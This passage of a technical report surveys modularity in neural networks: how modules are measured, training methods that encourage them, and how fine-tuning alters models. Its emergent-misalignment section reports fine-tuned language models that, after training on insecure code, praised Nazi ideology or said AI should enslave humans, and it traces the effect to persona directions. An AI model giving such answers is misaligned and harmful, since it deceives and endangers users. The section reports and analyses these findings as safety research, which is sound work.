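The softplus networks are modular at the level of neurons, which agrees with earlier research. In the tanh networks, removing the neurons that seemed specialized for one task harmed the other task at least as much. A program that searched for a better set of neurons raised the index only to 0.08. Rotated directions did separate the tasks, and skewed directions separated them more cleanly. The tanh networks are therefore modular for this pair of tasks, although earlier researchers had concluded from the lack of specialized neurons that tanh networks are not.

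The index for softplus is slightly lower with linear maps than with rotations. Every rotation is a linear map, so the best linear map can't be worse than the best rotation. The search evidently doesn't always find the best map, so a low index can mean that the search failed.

### What the vision and language results rest on

Saha and colleagues also report that image classifiers separate a picture's content from its style, and that language models separate grammar from meaning. They write in the abstract that these functions dissociate "under subspace ablation", but their experiments don't support this wording, because they removed blocks only from the recurrent networks. For vision and language, they used retrieval, looking up the nearest neighbours of an image or sentence within one block and counting how many shared the right property.

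The image experiment combined 100 scenes with 100 artistic styles and tested Swin-Base, an image classifier. With the linear map, pictures in the same style were 16 times as common among an image's nearest neighbours in the style block as in the content block. Pictures of the same scene were five times as common in the content block as in the style block. With a rotation, the ratios were about 7 and 2.6, and with a permutation both were close to 1, which means no separation. Most other types of classifier gave similar results. The main exception was the ResNet family, with ratios below 1.3 even for the linear map.

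The language models were small by current standards, with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers measured how much better the right block was than the wrong one at finding matching sentences, on a scale where 0 means no better and 1 means the wrong block never found a match. For Pythia 410M, the grammar score rose from 0.33 with a permutation to 0.85 with a rotation and 0.94 with a linear map. The meaning score rose from 0.16 to about two thirds with either of the more flexible maps. The researchers consider the meaning result less surprising because paraphrases often share words.

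Retrieval can show that a layer holds two kinds of information in separate places, but not that the rest of the network uses them separately. In the same paper, Saha and colleagues used an older method on the network that reports motion or colour, finding the single direction that best predicted the motion and the one that best predicted the colour. Each direction accounted for about three quarters of the variation in its quantity, yet removing either one changed the network's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The retrieval results alone can't rule out the same outcome for content and style, or for grammar and meaning. The researchers suggest an experiment they did not run, which is to remove the content block from an image classifier and see whether it still recognizes textures but no longer recognizes objects.

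### Whether the search finds modules or makes them

A flexible enough map might separate any two things, and the separation would then reflect the search more than the network. To test for this, Saha and colleagues ran several controls on the networks that report motion or colour. Their trained maps reached an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps that stretch the activity by the same amounts but in different directions, and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers.

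The method also found no separation where none was expected. When the researchers tried to separate comparing two stimuli from making the same comparison after a delay, the index never rose above 0.06 in either type of network, whatever block size or degree of stretching they allowed. On images, they found no separation when they trained with shuffled labels, or when they tried to separate the content of a digit's picture from the digit's identity, which depends on that content.

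These controls show that not just any map would work. In the recurrent networks, the test also differed from the training: the program trained each block to contain enough information for its task, while the researchers removed the block and measured the damage on new trials. The test was not fully independent of the training, because the program periodically estimated this damage during training and kept the map that scored best. The retrieval tests for images and language were more similar to the training, which had already brought matching examples closer together within each block.

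The controls do not address the choice of functions. The researchers chose two functions in advance, and the program searched for a map that would separate them. A success shows that the network's activity allows this separation, but not that the map is the only one that works. A different pair of functions might need a different map, and the method has so far been tried on only two functions at a time.

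The search did not assign the third block to either function. When Saha and colleagues removed it from the network that reports motion or colour, accuracy on both fell from 87 to about 72 percent. The two functions thus have separate parts that an experimenter can damage one at a time, but both also depend on the third block. To replace the motion block, a developer would have to know how it works together with the third block, which the damage experiments did not test.

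## Training methods that make networks more modular

Ordinary training scores only a network's final output, and a network with tangled parts can perform as well as one with separate parts. To make networks more modular, researchers have changed the goal, the penalty on connections, the loss, the number of weights, or which weights each example can update. Some of these ideas come from biology, where researchers wanted to know why living things have so many separable parts when simulated evolution usually produces tangled systems.

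### Goals that change but share sub-problems

Kashtan and Alon proposed in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005) that modules arise when the environment changes in a modular way. They used evolutionary algorithms, which copy the best candidates with random changes, generation after generation. They switched the goal every 20 generations, and each new goal combined the same sub-problems differently. For example, a network might first have to report whether a known pattern appears on both the left and the right of an image, and later whether one appears on either side. If separate parts of the network handle the two sides, only the step that combines their results has to change. Networks that evolved under these *modularly varying goals* became modular and adapted quickly, while those that evolved under a constant goal did not.

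The two-module system from earlier in this report shows why this could also work with gradient descent. Training on the sum left module A at 6 and module B at 2, although the correct values were 3 and 5. Suppose the programmer now asks for the difference, A − B, which should be −2. The loss becomes

L = (a − b + 2)² / 2

The slope is 6 for a and −6 for b, so training lowers a and raises b by equal amounts until they reach 3 and 5. The sum is already correct when the programmer switches back to it, so neither parameter moves. Adding the two losses gives a Hessian with 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so the modules are no longer coupled.

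This example is easier than the real problem because the programmer supplies the new rule for combining the modules. A network has to relearn that rule after every switch, and may change much else in the process. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009), Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues analysed a simple model mathematically to explain how varying goals can produce modules and speed up evolution.

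The effect depends on the details of the simulation. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, simulated gene networks faced alternating targets, but modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, even when only half of the relevant genes had to change. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) found in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* that mutations which add random numbers to the connections do not produce modularity except in special situations. Gradient descent also changes weights by addition, but its steps follow a slope and are not random, so this finding does not settle whether training will produce modularity. Still, success in one kind of simulated evolution is a poor guide to training.

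Attempts to make neural networks more modular have had mixed results. An informal attempt to repeat the 2005 experiment did not reproduce the result as published. The people who tried it suspected that rapidly switching between a few goals teaches a network to switch between those particular goals rather than to develop reusable parts.

Another small, informal experiment trained networks on pairs of handwritten digits, x and y, shown side by side. With a fixed goal, the network learned to return x + y. With varying goals, it had to return ax + by, and the experimenter drew new whole numbers for a and b after every ten passes through the data. The experimenter then replaced one digit and measured how much the network's internal activity changed, relative to the size of that activity. The average change was 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with varying goals. The smaller change is consistent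 with fewer neurons responding to both digits. But the experimenter ran each version only about four times, the network failed to learn once or twice with varying goals, and nobody tested whether damaging some neurons impaired recognition of only one digit.

Salatiello cites studies in which a related method, training on several tasks at once, made image networks and recurrent networks more modular. He suggests that the effect of varying goals may explain these results.

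### Charging for connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, kept the goal constant and penalised connections instead. Real nerve fibres take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay signals. They suspected that modules could be a by-product of keeping connections few and short.

Their networks received an image of eight pixels, four on each side, and had to report whether both sides contained a pattern of interest. In 50 trials, the evolutionary program selected networks only by their share of correct answers. In another 50, it also favoured networks with a smaller sum of squared connection lengths. This sum influenced selection only a quarter of the time, so performance counted for more. The table shows the results after 25,000 generations, except for the last row, which comes from further trials with networks that already performed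 perfectly.

| | Performance only | Performance and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate groups | 0% | 56% |
| Trials with neurons that solved each side's sub-problem perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |

In Clune and colleagues' experiment, penalizing networks for their connections improved performance as well as modularity. They suggest that performance improved because networks with fewer connections had fewer parameters to optimize. They also searched for the best-performing network at each combination of connection penalty and modularity, and found perfect performance in both modular and non-modular networks. Selection for performance alone therefore did not favour modularity. Among the networks with the lowest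 penalties, however, those that performed well were modular.

A connection cost can also raise the modularity score when a task has no separate parts. Clune and colleagues tested this with a task in which networks had to detect whether any four of the eight pixels were on, which requires information from every input. The networks with a connection cost were still more modular than those without one, though less so than on the divisible task. A higher score may therefore mean only that the network has fewer or shorter connections.

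These networks evolved by random mutation. Clune and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a learning algorithm produced more modularity when it also minimized connection length, but others using different algorithms did not replicate the result. Salatiello cites studies published between 1992 and 2023 in which a bias towards short connections led to modular artificial networks. The networks in the 1992 study divided tasks into sub-tasks, and those in a 2015 study were less likely to forget old tasks when learning new ones. Béna and Goodman trained sub-networks using gradients and found that they specialized only when very few connections joined them. They conclude that structure may promote functional modularity only when bottlenecks are extremely narrow.

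### Dropout and the case for regularization

*Regularization* means adding restrictions to training, usually so that a network does better on new examples. Some people have argued that common forms of it also make networks more modular. Dropout is the most interesting case because its inventors designed it to prevent co-adaptation. It switches off random neurons at every training step, often half of a layer, so a neuron is of little use if it only corrects the errors of one particular other neuron.

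The two-module system shows what this does and does not achieve. Suppose the training program switches each module off half the time, independently, and doubles the output of any module that is on, so that the average total is still a + b. The average loss is then

L = [(a + b − 8)² + a² + b²] / 2

The two extra terms come from the random variation in the total. Training now ends at a = b = 8/3 from any starting point, so it no longer preserves an accidental difference such as 6 and 2. But it makes the modules equal rather than finding the correct values of 3 and 5. The total is also too low, at about 5.3 instead of 8, though the gap shrinks as the number of parts grows. With 100 parts, the total would be 7.92.

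Dropout favours parts that can cover for each other, but these parts need not be separate modules. Two neurons could each carry the same mixture of two functions, and either could cover for the other without the functions being separated. This counters the argument, made by supporters of a link between dropout and modularity, that a system needs separate modules if some of them are to stand in for others. One supporter also conceded that dropout might make networks less modular, because training might connect each neuron to more of the earlier neurons to reduce the effect of missing inputs.

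The argument for penalties on large weights is that they act as a price on connections. But different penalties have different effects. Suppose a neuron needs a total of 8 from two inputs, the second of which contributes only half as much per unit of weight:

a + 0.5b = 8

Suppose two connections have non-negative weights a and b, and the network needs 2a + b = 16. An absolute-value penalty, a + b, is lowest at a = 8 and b = 0, which removes the second connection. A squared penalty, a² + b², is lowest at a = 6.4 and b = 3.2, which keeps both. The squared penalty, which is common, therefore discourages large weights without necessarily removing connections. The absolute-value penalty removes the connections that contribute least for their size, but these need not be the ones between parts of the network with different functions.

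The earlier measurements of clusters in trained networks support the claim for dropout but not for regularization in general, since an L1 (absolute-value) penalty had the opposite effect on pruned networks trained on digits. Even the dropout result concerns structure more than function, because researchers found little specialization when they silenced those clusters.

### Adding clusters to the loss

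Instead of hoping for modules as a by-product, a developer can put a measure of modularity into the loss. Golechha and colleagues took this approach in work from 2024 and 2025, including *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (2025). They assign neurons to groups and calculate the share of the squared weights that lies within the groups:

C = Σ w² (within groups) / Σ w² (all)

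Training minimizes the ordinary loss minus λC, where λ sets the importance of the clusters. In the small network used to illustrate the n-cut, two weights of 3 lie inside the groups and two weights of 1 lie between them, so C is 18/20, or 0.9. If all four weights were 2, C would be 0.5. Because C is differentiable with respect to every weight, gradient descent can shrink the links between groups throughout training.

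The developer can assign a network's hidden neurons to groups arbitrarily before training, because neurons in the same layer are interchangeable at that point and training can determine each group's function. Golechha and colleagues trained image classifiers and small language models this way and reported that these models learned smaller and more separate circuits than ordinary networks.

A high C does not establish this, because C depends on the scale of the weights as well as on what the network computes. Suppose one ReLU neuron has a single incoming weight of 3, from its own group, and another has a weight of 1 from its own group and 1 from the other. For this layer, C is 10/11, or about 0.91. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 raises the layer's C to about 0.999, although the network computes the same function and the second neuron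 relies on the other group as much as before. Researchers who train a network to optimize a structural score therefore need a separate test of function, such as silencing each group.

### Removing almost all the weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, without setting any groups in advance. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to so many others that spreading a concept across them has little drawback, which makes superposition easy. If each neuron has only a few connections, spreading a concept leaves fewer of them for other computations.

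After each training step, the program keeps the weights that are largest in magnitude in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. Suppose it may keep two weights out of four, and they are now 0.90, 0.05, 0 and 0. If the next update changes them to 0.91, 0.03, 0.04 and −0.01, the program keeps 0.91 and 0.04, so the third weight replaces the second. A weight that was set to zero can return because the program still computes its gradient. Training begins with all the weights and gradually lowers the number allowed, down to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Gao and colleagues also limited the activations, so that about one in four was nonzero.

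To test whether sparsity separated functions, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two ways of continuing some code. In one, it has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a program searched for the smallest *circuit*, a subset of components and connections that could do the task with a loss of at most 0.15 while everything outside it was fixed at its average activity. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit from a sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task.

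The circuit for closing quotations has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A node is a single neuron, or one channel through which a component reads or passes on information, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The circuit works in two steps:

1. In the first layer of neurons, one neuron responds to either kind of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
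2. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where the model has to choose the closing mark.

A second circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The full model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Because the researchers predicted this failure before seeing it, the result is stronger evidence than the diagram alone.

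A small circuit is not necessarily a module. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. Gao and colleagues find this encouraging because 41 connections are few enough for a person to trace. But the other 32 may serve other behaviours, and only some of the circuit's nodes kept the same meaning across all the training text, so replacing the circuit could affect more than quotation marks. The components of the bracket circuit are more entangled, with 283 such connections. The researchers also chose the three circuits they worked out by hand because those circuits looked simple, and each took about a day.

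Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Better methods could reduce some of this, such as the computation wasted on neurons that stop responding to any input. But Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, and they consider it infeasible to train a leading model this way. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made it more capable and its circuits simpler. But they had not managed to keep circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

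They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations between the two models' activity at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test on a different task. The method might let developers use sparse models to study dense ones, but so far the evidence comes from models with four layers.

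### Explaining one weight at a time

The circuits above concern tasks that the researchers chose. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single weight has a describable use across the whole range of training text. They set one weight to zero and found the places where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules that might describe those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

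To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and then everywhere except where it did not. If L₀ is the model's normal loss and L₁ its loss with the weight removed everywhere, they calculated

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_not − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

L_rule is the loss when the weight is active only where the rule applies, and L_not is the loss when it is active only elsewhere. For example, suppose the normal loss is 2.00 and removing the weight raises it to 2.10. If L_rule is 2.01 and L_not is 2.08, recovery is 0.9 and the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, here 0.8. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. The second condition excludes rules that succeed only because they apply almost everywhere.

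Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled nonzero weights from the layers of neurons in four small models and tested the chosen rules on new text. To count towards the strictest result, a weight had to score well on average over ten separate samples, reliably enough to rule out chance.

| Model | Training text | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model by Gao and colleagues | Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
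| Drori's sparse model | Simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | Simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | General text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori trained two models with the same architecture on the same stories, and in this like-for-like comparison sparsity raised the strict rate from 1.5 to 9.6 percent. The 15.0 and 0.4 percent rates come from models that also differ in other ways, including their training text. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 percent for sparse models, which doesn't match these results.

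Even in the best model, 85 percent of the sampled weights failed the strict test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the rules can describe only nearby words, so a weight may have a clear use that no such rule can express. The choice of language model changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models. Sparse models have more weights with larger effects, which were easier to explain, but they also did better when compared on weights with similar effects.

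When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that most parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, they count the zeros, which need none. The rules also describe when a weight matters, but not what it does. A label that fits a neuron can miss distinctions among its weights. For example, one neuron seemed simply to detect numbers, but its nine incoming weights had rules for different kinds of numbers, such as one-digit and two-digit ones.

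Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, tried a constraint that takes much less computation. An attention head passes on a list of numbers, called values, from each position in the text. Oskin restricted each value to between 0 and 1, so that it can work as a detector for some feature, and added penalties that favour rare and decisive responses. In models with 125 million parameters, 44 to 62 percent of the value channels became selective detectors, depending on the design. The models did about as well as a conventional one on standard language tests, although one design was worse at predicting text.

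The results depended heavily on which part of the head was constrained. When Oskin forced the heads' output to correspond to words in the vocabulary, the heads learned to produce the same output regardless of the text, because favouring common words was enough to lower the loss. He therefore restricted what a head detects and left its output free. Each result comes from a single training run, and a selective detector is not enough to make a module, since several behaviours may depend on it.

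### Sending chosen data to chosen weights

Another approach is to decide which weights may learn from which examples. Cloud and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, call this *gradient routing*. The usual update gains one factor:

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η · mᵢ(x) · ∂L/∂θᵢ

Here mᵢ(x) is 1 if example x may change parameter i and 0 if it may not. A developer who wants to keep knowledge of biology in one place could let biology texts change only a reserved block of weights, even though the whole network still processes those texts.

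Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into a list of numbers and then reconstruct the images from that list. Images of 0 to 4 could train the network only through the first half of the list, and images of 5 to 9 only through the second. A new decoder that received only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9 but not 0 to 4. In language models, they used the same routing method to concentrate a chosen kind of knowledge in a few components, which they then deleted.

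Developers could also keep a model from learning biology by removing biology texts from its training data, but they will miss some. Routing may help with the texts they miss. Once the reserved block has learned a topic from labelled texts, it also responds to unlabelled texts on that topic and reduces the error on them, so the other weights have less to learn. Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a variant of routing on a model trained on English Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, deleting the reserved weights gave a better balance between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than filtering the data did.

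Of the methods so far, this one comes closest to specifying a component in advance. But the developer specifies where the component's training signal comes from, and has to be able to label that source. Biology texts also require grammar and general reasoning, which the rest of the network learns from other texts. Routing also doesn't require the reserved block to represent biology in any particular way, so the developer may know what deleting the block removes without knowing how the block works.

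### Mixtures of experts

A *mixture-of-experts* model has several subnetworks, called experts, in place of some of its ordinary layers. A small network called a router selects experts for each *token*, a word or piece of a word, and the model adds up their outputs. In Salatiello's notation, the result is

g(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ mⱼ(x)

where mⱼ(x) is the output of a selected expert and αⱼ is its weight in the sum. Developers use this design mainly to save computation, because most experts stay idle for any one token.

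The training loss doesn't require experts to divide the work by subject. Developers usually also encourage the router to spread tokens evenly across the experts, which works against having an expert for a rare subject. In 2024, Mistral AI examined Mixtral, a language model with eight experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, and found no obvious assignment of experts to topics such as biology or philosophy. The router's choices seemed to depend more on the form of the text. For example, it often sent the same word to the same expert. The study covered only one model and measured which experts were active, not how the model would perform without them.

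Dense connections inside an expert can also hide several functions. For this reason, Gao and colleagues distinguish their method from mixtures of experts, in which almost all the weights are nonzero. They suggest combining the two, so that each token uses few experts and each expert has few connections.

Mathematical results on simpler networks also suggest that dividing the architecture into modules is not enough. *On the specialization of neural modules* analyses linear networks on tasks whose parts can recur in new combinations. Undivided networks could represent a solution that generalises to new combinations, but gradient descent did not find it for any dataset in the class studied. Networks with separate modules could learn one only under certain conditions.

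## How later fine-tuning changes the whole

Developers usually *fine-tune* a trained network, which means training it further on a narrower set of data or goals, for example to make it follow instructions or solve arithmetic problems. Fine-tuning typically takes much smaller steps than the original training, but it is still whole-system tuning, so a developer who wants to change one behaviour has no guarantee that the others will stay the same.

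### Changing anything changes everything

In 2015, Google engineers Sculley, Holt and colleagues argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that learned systems mix their inputs so thoroughly that nobody can improve one in isolation. They called this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the distribution of one input's values changes, retraining may change the weights of all the others.

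Suppose a program estimates how far the outdoor temperature is from its yearly average by adding up the readings of three thermometers, each multiplied by a weight. Each thermometer has a random error that varies as much as the temperature itself. The average squared error is then lowest when each weight is 0.25. If an engineer replaces the first thermometer with a perfect one and retrains the program, the best weights become 1, 0 and 0. The other two thermometers work as before, but the program no longer uses them.

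A system can be damaged without being retrained. Sculley and colleagues describe a model trained on a badly calibrated input. Its parameters compensate for the error, so correcting the input later disrupts its predictions. In the taxi example from the beginning of this report, the right fare was 3 euros per kilometre. If the distance meter reads 20 percent too low, training settles on 3.75 euros instead. Once someone repairs the meter, every fare is 25 percent too high.

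The argument for the slogan "changing anything changes everything" supports only a weaker claim. Sculley and colleagues wrote that the other weights *may* change, and in the two-module example with independent inputs, the best value of one parameter did not depend on the other. Finding out how much of a system a particular round of fine-tuning changes therefore requires measurement.

### Fine-tuning that leaves old mechanisms in place

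In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained a small language model to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. In one version, 99.9 percent of the counting examples asked for the letter *a*. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count *b*, using strings in which *b* occurred exactly once more than *a*. The model could get these right by counting *a* and adding one. It did well on new strings with the same pattern but badly on strings without it.

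When the researchers removed between 5 and 15 neurons, the model could count *a* again and got worse at its new task. They call such a small addition to an existing capability a "wrapper". In a more realistic test, they fine-tuned story-writing models to stop using plot twists, then trained them for 30 steps to use twists again. Between 44 and 88 percent of the stories then had a twist, compared with 31 percent for a model that had never seen twists in its original training. Fine-tuning had evidently suppressed the capability without deleting it. But these were small models, and larger learning rates changed the underlying computation more.

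Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, found similar continuity in Llama-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. The model read which object was in each of seven boxes and had to name the object in one of them. The researchers found 72 attention heads that could do this as well as the whole model with all other heads fixed at their average activity. They then tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

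| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, small added correction | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, original weights | 82% | 72% |

Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly strengthened a mechanism that already existed. The table clearly shows that the old mechanism survived. It is less clear that this mechanism accounts for the improvement, because arithmetic training raised the whole model's accuracy by 16 points but raised the accuracy of the 72 heads by only six or seven. When the researchers searched the two arithmetic models again, they found circuits of 175 heads that included roughly all of the original ones. A claim about which heads do a task can therefore remain true after fine-tuning but become incomplete.

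### Narrow training with broad effects

Other fine-tuning has changed behaviour far from its target. The best-known case is *emergent misalignment*, first reported in February 2025. In the journal version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with programming. Every response in the training data was code with a security flaw that the response did not mention.

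The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, as expected. The researchers then asked it eight open questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. A second language model rated 20 percent of the answers as misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 percent.

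Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code models with three kinds of control:

- Models fine-tuned on secure code.
- Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code models, by contrast, usually still refused such requests.
- Models fine-tuned on the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching.

None of the controls showed similar misalignment. The control that used the same insecure code is the most informative because it shows that learning to write such code cannot by itself explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent implied by the training examples.

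Fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned models on number sequences from a language model that had been instructed to be evil, leaving the instructions out of the training data. These models gave misaligned answers, most often when the questions were formatted like the training data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that number sequences from a misaligned model can pass on misalignment even after researchers remove numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

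The reported rates of misalignment call for caution because they depend on which questions are asked and how the answers are scored. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the original study found misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on its eight selected questions but only 6 percent on a wider set of 48. In Nadaf's own experiments with a model of 14 billion parameters, insecure code led to rates of 1.8 to 5.2 percent. The crucial control, the same code with an educational purpose, led to 4.5 to 8.0 percent, which did not replicate the original result. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that rates shift substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold.

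### Tracing the effect to a few directions

One clue to the cause is how small a change is enough. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains only a correction to them. In its smallest form, the correction to a table of weights W is a single column b multiplied by a single row a. Apart from a fixed scaling factor, a layer with input h then returns

Wh + b(a · h)

so fine-tuning can only add more or less of one fixed direction, b. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which a single correction of this kind produced emergent misalignment.

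Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. From 2.1 million learned directions, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and added each one to the original model's activity. Ten stood out for their effect on misalignment. The strongest, named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar results in four other models, where a single direction could raise misalignment to as much as 62 percent.

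Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during its original training. When the model is fine-tuned on bad advice, strengthening a malicious character lowers the loss by making such advice more likely, but it also affects answers on other subjects. This would explain the broad effect without any change to the separate mechanisms for those subjects.

Nadaf tested whether the relevant directions exist before fine-tuning. He had an ordinary model read the same responses twice, once with a description of the speaker as reckless and once as careful, and calculated the directions in which its activity differed. He then fine-tuned the model while removing these directions from its activity h at each step:

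h ← h − UUᵀh

where the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace. Misalignment fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model produced up to 45.4 percent misalignment.

But removing the subspace also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so Nadaf did not separate that behaviour from broad misalignment. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing a small set of weights before fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment, and concludes that these weights are largely separable from the narrow behaviour. Both results could be right, since Nadaf removed directions of activity rather than weights, but neither settles whether broad misalignment depends on a separate part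 of the model.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for attention heads shared by misaligned models. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. For each version, they ranked heads by how far each head's output moved the original model's activity in the direction associated with misalignment. Three heads ranked in the top five in all three versions. The researchers then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model.

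| Misaligned answers | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Five random heads replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

Five of the model's 576 heads thus carry much of the effect, at least on the nine questions in this test. Fine-tuning may still have changed the model mainly elsewhere, with these heads only passing the change on. The replacement outputs came from a complete run of the original model, so they also lacked whatever fine-tuning had changed in earlier layers. The remaining 11 to 23 percent of misaligned answers must arise some other way.

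These studies support the claim that certain directions can control emergent misalignment, but not that one direction explains it. Wang and colleagues found that different training data led to different mixtures of bad behaviour, none of which matched the effect of any single direction. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that, in artificial tasks, one direction could induce the effect but only partly reverse it. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the subspace out of the weights after training, and the tendency remained after each. In the clearest case, about 97 percent of the activity pattern that carried the tendency formed again inside the subspace he had cleared.

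Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment almost to zero with 35 training steps on secure code. Such a quick recovery might suggest that the misalignment is shallow. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw an even faster recovery in another model, after only 40 examples of safe financial advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. Their result shows that a superficial difference between datasets can look like a change in the model's values, though it doesn't refute the earlier result, which came from a different model and different data.

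### Adding and subtracting fine-tuning

Another way to study a round of fine-tuning is to treat its whole effect on the weights as one component. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) defines a *task vector* τ as the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights:

τ = θ_tuned − θ_base

θ_new = θ_base + λτ

With λ = 1, the second formula returns the fine-tuned model. A negative λ is meant to remove a behaviour. To combine several tasks, developers add their task vectors, each with its own multiplier:

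θ_new = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

This merging needs no further training. According to the 2022 paper, it can produce a model that is good at all the tasks, sometimes better than the models fine-tuned on a single task.

Because training couples weights, it is not obvious why adding task vectors should work. Suppose a program returns ax₁ + bx₂ and both weights start at 0. In task 1, x₂ is always 0 and the correct answer is 3x₁, so the task vector is (3, 0). In task 2, x₁ is always 0 and the correct answer is 5x₂, so the task vector is (0, 5). Their sum, (3, 5), does both tasks perfectly because training on each task doesn't change the weight the other uses.

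Suppose instead that in task 2 the two inputs are always equal and the correct answer is five times either of them. Gradient descent raises both weights equally and stops at (2.5, 2.5). Adding the task vectors now gives the weights (5.5, 2.5), which return 5.5x₁ instead of 3x₁ on task 1 and eight times the input instead of five times on task 2. The weights (3, 2) would give the right answer on both tasks, and training on both together would find them. Multiplying the first task vector by ⅓ and the second by 0.8 before adding them also gives these weights, but a developer would normally find those multipliers by testing the merged model, which is whole-system tuning again. In a network with millions of weights, two multipliers usually can't fix every conflict between the tasks.

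Layers add a second source of interference. In the two-layer network that returns vux, let u and v both start at 1. If one task vector raises u by 1 and another raises v by 1, each alone raises the output by x, but together they raise it by 3x. If each increase is only 0.1, the separate effects add up to 0.2x and the joint effect is 0.21x, so small changes combine almost without interference. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) similarly attributes successful merging to the merged model's internal activity being approximately the sum of the separate models' activities.

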